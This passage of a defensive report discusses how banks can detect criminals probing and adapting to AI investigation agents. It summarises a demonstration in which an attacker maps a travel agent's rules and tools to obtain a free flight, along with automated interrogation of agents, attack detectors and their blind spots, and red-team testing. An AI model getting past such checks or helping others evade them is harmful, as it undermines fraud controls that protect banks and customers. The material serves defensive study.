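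An update can also conceal an attack. If the new version is stricter but criminals have meanwhile learned to avoid escalation, the two effects may cancel out and the monthly figure stays at 12%. The replay would show 14% on the old cases, and the two-point gap would be the first sign that the customers had changed.

Before comparing versions in a replay, the bank should run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary without any update. Stored search results make the test repeatable, but the new version may run a search whose results were not stored. The bank can mark those cases and leave them out of the main comparison. It can check the tools in a separate replay that uses them live. If the agent behaves as before with stored results but differently with live ones, a data source has changed.

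The bank should also run the replay on a schedule, to catch updates it doesn't know about. It has to keep the stored cases out of the agent's library of precedents, and developers shouldn't use them to adjust the instructions, or the agent will do better on the replay than on real work. The set should include known criminals as well as ordinary customers, because a new version may escalate the same number of cases as the old one but choose the wrong ones.

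A replay set can't show whether the agent's judgements are still right, because its labels date from when the bank collected the cases. If launderers have since adopted a story that used to come from honest customers, the agent will keep clearing that story in the replay, and the bank will count each clearance as correct. The bank can correct this only by investigating recent cases.

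## Detecting the probing itself, and auditing cleared cases

Investigating recent cases is slow, and the file of a criminal who has learned what works may look ordinary. The criminal's earlier failed attempts may be easier to spot. *From Recon to Free Flights*, by Amit (2026) of the internet security company Akamai, follows an attacker who studies an AI travel agent's rules and tools, then gets it to book a flight without payment.

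The case is a demonstration, and its travel agent, Varda, is fictional. Amit notes that each stage leaves detectable patterns but does not list them, so the last column of the table is inferred from the attacker's steps.

| Stage | What the attacker wanted to know | Trace a defender could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | When the agent will issue a ticket | Repeated borderline requests and refusals, and questions about procedure |
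| Tools | Which functions the agent can call | Questions about functions and their inputs |
| Payment format | What a successful payment looks like to the agent | An ordinary purchase, then a request for the raw output |
| Records | How the system identifies flights and bookings | Requests for internal reference numbers |
| Attack | Nothing more | A booking whose payment reference matches no payment |

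The last trace is the most reliable, because software only has to look up the payment. The others require judgement, since honest customers also ask how things work. Amit recommends that every tool check its own inputs and that a monitor watch for the earlier stages. Akamai sells such a monitor. The article does not measure how often one would have caught the attacker.

### Probing of real systems

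Akamai has also asked real chatbots on more than 170 websites plain questions. The chatbots answered 85% of questions about what they could do and 40% of those about what they would refuse to do. Any direct answer counted as a success, so some of the other results are weaker than they look. For example, 45% of replies answered whether the chatbot could take actions through other systems, but only 24% of those, or about 11% of the total, said that it could.

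An attacker can automate this questioning. In *Interrogators* (2025), published by the SANS Institute, a program questioned a deliberately vulnerable demonstration agent from outside and, in its best runs, found all of the agent's tools.

Criminals may already be probing AI systems. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning For Your AI Deployments and Middleware* describes two campaigns that the security firm GreyNoise recorded on decoy servers between October 2025 and January 2026. In one, somebody sent simple questions to find out which AI models were reachable. In the other, somebody tried to make AI systems contact an outside address, which would prove that a user could influence their actions. Zenity Labs thinks criminals are more likely than researchers to have run the second campaign. Both campaigns looked for badly configured software, so they don't show that anyone was studying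 how a bank's agent judges customers.

Renner can rarely question an investigation agent the way Amit's attacker questioned Varda. He mostly probes it through applications, payments and invoices, which leave traces in separate files.

### A detector for suspicious conversations

In *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a detector that follows a whole conversation. It runs after an agent proposes an action and before the agent carries it out. Depending on the risk score, the detector allows the action, restricts it (for example by asking for confirmation) or blocks it.

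The detector is a conventional model made of decision trees. It uses 42 features in five groups:

- the current message, such as its length and suspicious keywords;
- the conversation so far, such as retries and refused actions;
- the tool the agent wants to use, and whether it fits the request;
- the surrounding material, such as untrusted web pages or sensitive files;
- signs borrowed from fraud detection, such as a burst of risky actions or an email recipient the system has not seen before.

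The researchers generated 12,000 artificial conversations from templates and kept 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. They scored each detector at every step of a conversation, so recall is the share of steps in attacks that the detector flagged. A detector can miss several steps and still stop the attack if it flags one in time.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attacks stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
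| Keyword filter | 100% | 25% | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Language model, current message | 100% | 15% | 15% | 43 ms |
| Language model, last three turns | 99% | 55% | 77% | 43 ms |
| Decision trees, 42 features | 90% | 66% | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The 90% precision depends on how common attacks were in the test. If half of the roughly 6,000 scored steps came from attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates at a bank where one step in 1,000 belonged to an attack, fewer than 1% of the detector's flags would be correct. The bank would have to set a much higher threshold for flagging, and the detector would then miss more attacks.

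The test was also easy because all the attacks followed four patterns, such as reading a sensitive file and then emailing it to an outsider, and Yu and colleagues designed several features to catch those patterns. No attacker in the test knew about the detector or tried to avoid it. The attacks were meant to steal data or misuse tools, so the results provide little evidence about customers who want a favourable decision.

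The comparison between detectors is still useful. No single message in these conversations revealed much, and the detectors that looked at several turns stopped more attacks. A bank has the same reason to look at several applications together, but it first has to work out which ones are connected.

### Linking attempts across accounts

Online shops and travel sites have long faced this problem. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how Booking.com and similar firms group attempts that share an internet address, an email address or a date. An investigator who sees the whole group has better evidence and can act on many attempts at once. The paper adds that few researchers have studied how best to form the groups.

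A bank can only group attempts by details it has recorded. According to Zenity Labs, two widely used agent platforms, from Amazon and Microsoft, do not log the user's IP address unless the customer sets this up. A bank that discovers this after an attack can't recover the missing addresses.

Criminals can respond by spreading attempts over many identities. Suppose a bank investigates whenever five refused applications share a device, phone number or address. A criminal can then use each set of device, phone number and address for four attempts without triggering an investigation. Making 300 attempts, about as many as FRAUD-RLA's attacker used for its early learning, would take 75 sets. At an invented price of $150 per set, these would cost $11,250, compared with $150 for the single set needed if the bank didn't link applications. If the bank investigates after three shared refusals, the criminal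 needs 150 sets, which cost $22,500.

The lower limit also catches more honest people. If 400 students in one hall of residence apply in September and the bank refuses 5% of them, 20 refusals will share an address. The bank should therefore compare refusals with the total number of applications from that address, so that it treats five refusals out of six as abnormal but not 20 out of 400.

A mule network already controls many phones and identities, so using a new one for each attempt may add little cost. Changing names and devices hides who made the attempts, but the attempts still leave a pattern, because a criminal who is learning tends to change something after a refusal and repeat what worked after an approval.

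Suppose the bank finds 60 pairs of closely similar applications under different names. It had refused the first application in 40 pairs, and in 30 of those (75%) the second application used a different kind of document. It had approved the first application in the other 20 pairs, and only four of the second applications (20%) used a different kind of document. If the similarities were coincidences, the bank's decision on one applicant should not affect what the next one submits. The difference between the two rates is about four standard deviations, so somebody is probably reacting to the bank's decisions. The criminal could hide this by also changing the kind of document after approvals, but would then give up a method known to work.

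### Old methods that come back

Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters occasionally retry old methods to see whether the system still catches them. They offer this as industry experience and give no figures, but it makes sense, because retrying an old method takes almost no effort and any update to the system might have made it work again.

Firms can miss these retries if they retire old fraud rules. Investigators often write a temporary rule for a new kind of fraud and retire it once the model learns to recognise the fraud. A bank could instead keep the old rules running to record matches without blocking anyone. If a forged template then turns up in one application after eight months' absence, the bank knows that somebody may be trying it again.

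The bank should respond most urgently if that application passed. Tax and colleagues observe that fraudsters gradually use successful methods more, so one successful retry may come days or weeks before many copies. Counting matches is also useful in the weeks after each update of the agent, when criminals have the most reason to try again.

### Random review of cleared cases

A criminal who already knows what works doesn't need to probe. To find such criminals, a bank can have analysts reopen a random sample of cleared cases and investigate them from scratch.

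Suppose 0.1% of cleared cases are adapted crime, meaning crime that has learned to get past the agent, and reviewers recognise half of it. Each review then has a 0.05% chance of finding one. The chance that 200 reviews in a week find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

At that rate, the bank waits about ten weeks on average for the first find, with a 5% chance of waiting 30 or more. With 1,000 reviews a week, the weekly chance of a find rises to 39% and the average wait falls to two and a half weeks.

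Assuming that reviewers recognise half is optimistic. The loan reviewers in the study by Ren and colleagues noticed only 11% of forgeries, although nobody had told them to look for any. At that rate, 200 reviews a week have a 2.2% chance of finding a case in any given week, and the average wait is about 46 weeks. Better reviews can therefore help as much as more reviews. A reviewer who phones the supplier on the invoice may learn something new, whereas one who rereads the agent's report will tend to repeat its mistakes.

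An audit that finds no crime is weak evidence that none was missed. If reviewers check 2,000 cleared cases over ten weeks and find no crime, and they recognise half of the criminal cases they review, the bank can be 95% confident only that adapted crime makes up less than 0.3% of cleared cases. If it clears 10,000 cases a week, it could still be missing up to 30 criminal cases every week.

Once the bank finds one wrongly cleared case, it can search its other cleared cases for the same details, such as a supplier that doesn't exist, just as it can after finding a forged document.

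The sample should include customers the bank trusts most. Tax and colleagues describe systems that permanently mark some important customers as trustworthy and warn that a fraudster who gets this status could do a lot of damage. Software outside the agent should choose the sample, so that a manipulated agent can't influence which of its decisions analysts see.

### Reviews just below the alert level

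Random review of cleared alerts can't find activity that never triggered an alert, so banks also sample activity just below their alert levels. This is called below-the-line testing. If a monitoring rule fires at $9,000, for example, analysts might examine a sample of customers who deposited between $8,000 and $9,000. If many turn out to be suspicious, the level is too high.

The same idea can make reviews of the agent's clearances more productive. Suppose the 10% of cleared cases closest to escalation contain half of the adapted crime. Adapted crime is then five times as common in that group as among all cleared cases, so 200 reviews there have a 39% chance of finding an instance, the same chance as 1,000 random reviews.

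But a criminal may get past the agent by a wide margin, as the simulated attackers who defeated margin monitoring did. A bank that reviewed only cases near the boundary would never find that criminal. With 100 reviews near the boundary and 100 chosen at random from all cleared cases, the weekly chance is about 26%. That is lower than 39%, but any cleared case can be selected for review.

### Seeded cases and red teams

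The calculation above depends on how much crime reviewers recognise. A bank can measure this with seeded cases, which are invented cases with known answers that it mixes into the ordinary work without telling the people or agents handling them. If the agent escalates 80 of 100 seeded criminals, its true escalation rate for that kind of case is probably between about 72% and 88%. The bank has to make sure that seeded cases never lead to a real SAR or enter the agent's library of precedents.

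In a red-team exercise, people the bank has hired or assigned try to beat the system, as Doyensec did with Unit21's platform. They can change tactics after each reply, which a seeded case cannot do.

| Method | What the bank learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | Roughly how much crime the agent clears | Crime that reviewers don't recognise |
| Seeded cases | How often the agent or reviewers catch a known method | Methods nobody at the bank has thought of |
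| Red team | Whether a determined attacker can find a way through, and how | How often real criminals use that way |

The methods work best together. When the red team finds a way through, the bank can turn it into seeded cases and check every month that the fix still works. The bank can also give seeded cases to the reviewers to see how far to trust a random review that found nothing.

A red team can also test whether the bank notices probing. The team should see only what a customer would see, and the bank should record how many attempts the team made before it succeeded and before anyone raised an alarm. If the team succeeded on its 60th attempt, an alarm on the 15th would have given the bank a chance to stop it, but an alarm on the 200th would have come too late. The staff who handle alarms should not know about the exercise in advance, or they will be unusually alert.

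### How much to tell a rejected customer

A bank can also slow probing by revealing less. Akamai points out that a chatbot that explains what it won't do also shows which wording triggers a refusal. Amit found that asking an agent about its procedure often produces a close paraphrase of its instructions. A compliance agent should therefore not write its own refusals, and the bank's software can send one of a few fixed messages instead.

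Vague refusal messages slow a criminal down but don't stop them. Suppose an application has eight parts and the bank rejects it because of one. If the refusal names that part, the criminal can correct it on the next attempt. If it gives no reason, the criminal needs four or five attempts on average when changing one part at a time, and possibly fewer when changing several at once. The bank benefits mostly because each extra attempt gives it another chance to link the attempts to each other.

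Vague refusals mostly harm honest customers, who make up most of the people a bank turns away. In the earlier example of GPT-5 checking 10,000 applications, about nine in ten rejected applicants would be honest, and they would have to guess what went wrong. Inviting them to a branch would reduce the harm, because an employee could check the original document and explain the problem.

A bank can also delay its replies. If it answers all applications at the end of the day, a criminal can no longer make 20 attempts in an afternoon, each based on the last reply. The criminal could get around this by submitting 20 variations at once, but similar applications are easier to link when they arrive on the same day. Honest customers also wait a few hours longer, which matters little to someone opening a savings account but a lot to someone whose wages are due.

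The bank can also vary its checks, asking one applicant for a live video, another for a tax document and a third for a small payment from an existing account. A criminal then learns less from one attempt that will help with the next. But this works only if every check is strong. If one of four is weak and the bank chooses at random, a criminal who keeps applying will get the weak one after about four attempts on average. Some checks are much harder for certain customers, such as people without a smartphone, so the bank needs to let them ask for an alternative that is still hard for criminals to pass.

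### What American regulators require

The firmest testing duty for American banks comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires independent testing of their AML programs. The new program rules FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would keep this duty (DLA Piper, 2026). McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* lists independent testing as one of the four core parts of a program under the proposal. The comment period ran until 9 June 2026, and the rules would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued the final version (K2 Integrity, 2026), so banks remain under the old rules until at least June 2027.

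Guidance on models is looser. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced new guidance. It comes from the three main federal bank regulators, which are the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The bulletin withdrew the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used for AML. The new guidance discusses testing, validation and monitoring, but regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

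It also leaves out simple rules with no statistical theory behind them, and it leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A bank's alert system could therefore be only partly covered. The guidance covers a statistical model that scores payments, but probably not a fixed dollar threshold, nor the language model agent that reads the alerts. The regulators said they planned to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

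The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and testing is one of its 16 components. It suggests that a bank's controls could be stricter where an agent's failure or misuse would do more harm, however simple the technology is. By that standard, an agent that can close alerts on its own would deserve more testing than one that drafts reports.

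Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no enforceable requirements either, and that the extent and frequency of testing may depend on how important the system is. It also says that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events matters because crimes adapted to evade detection barely affect the average.

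Nevertheless, regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September an association of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI.

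For smaller banks, the independent test may matter more. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* describes AML examination procedures, in force since February 2026, for banks with up to $30 billion in assets. They let OCC examiners rely more heavily on a bank's independent testing if it is satisfactory. The testing requirement does not specify how to test a language model agent, so a bank could probably satisfy it without ever testing the agent against an attacker who adapts. If the examiner then relies on that test, nobody will have checked whether the agent can withstand such an attacker.
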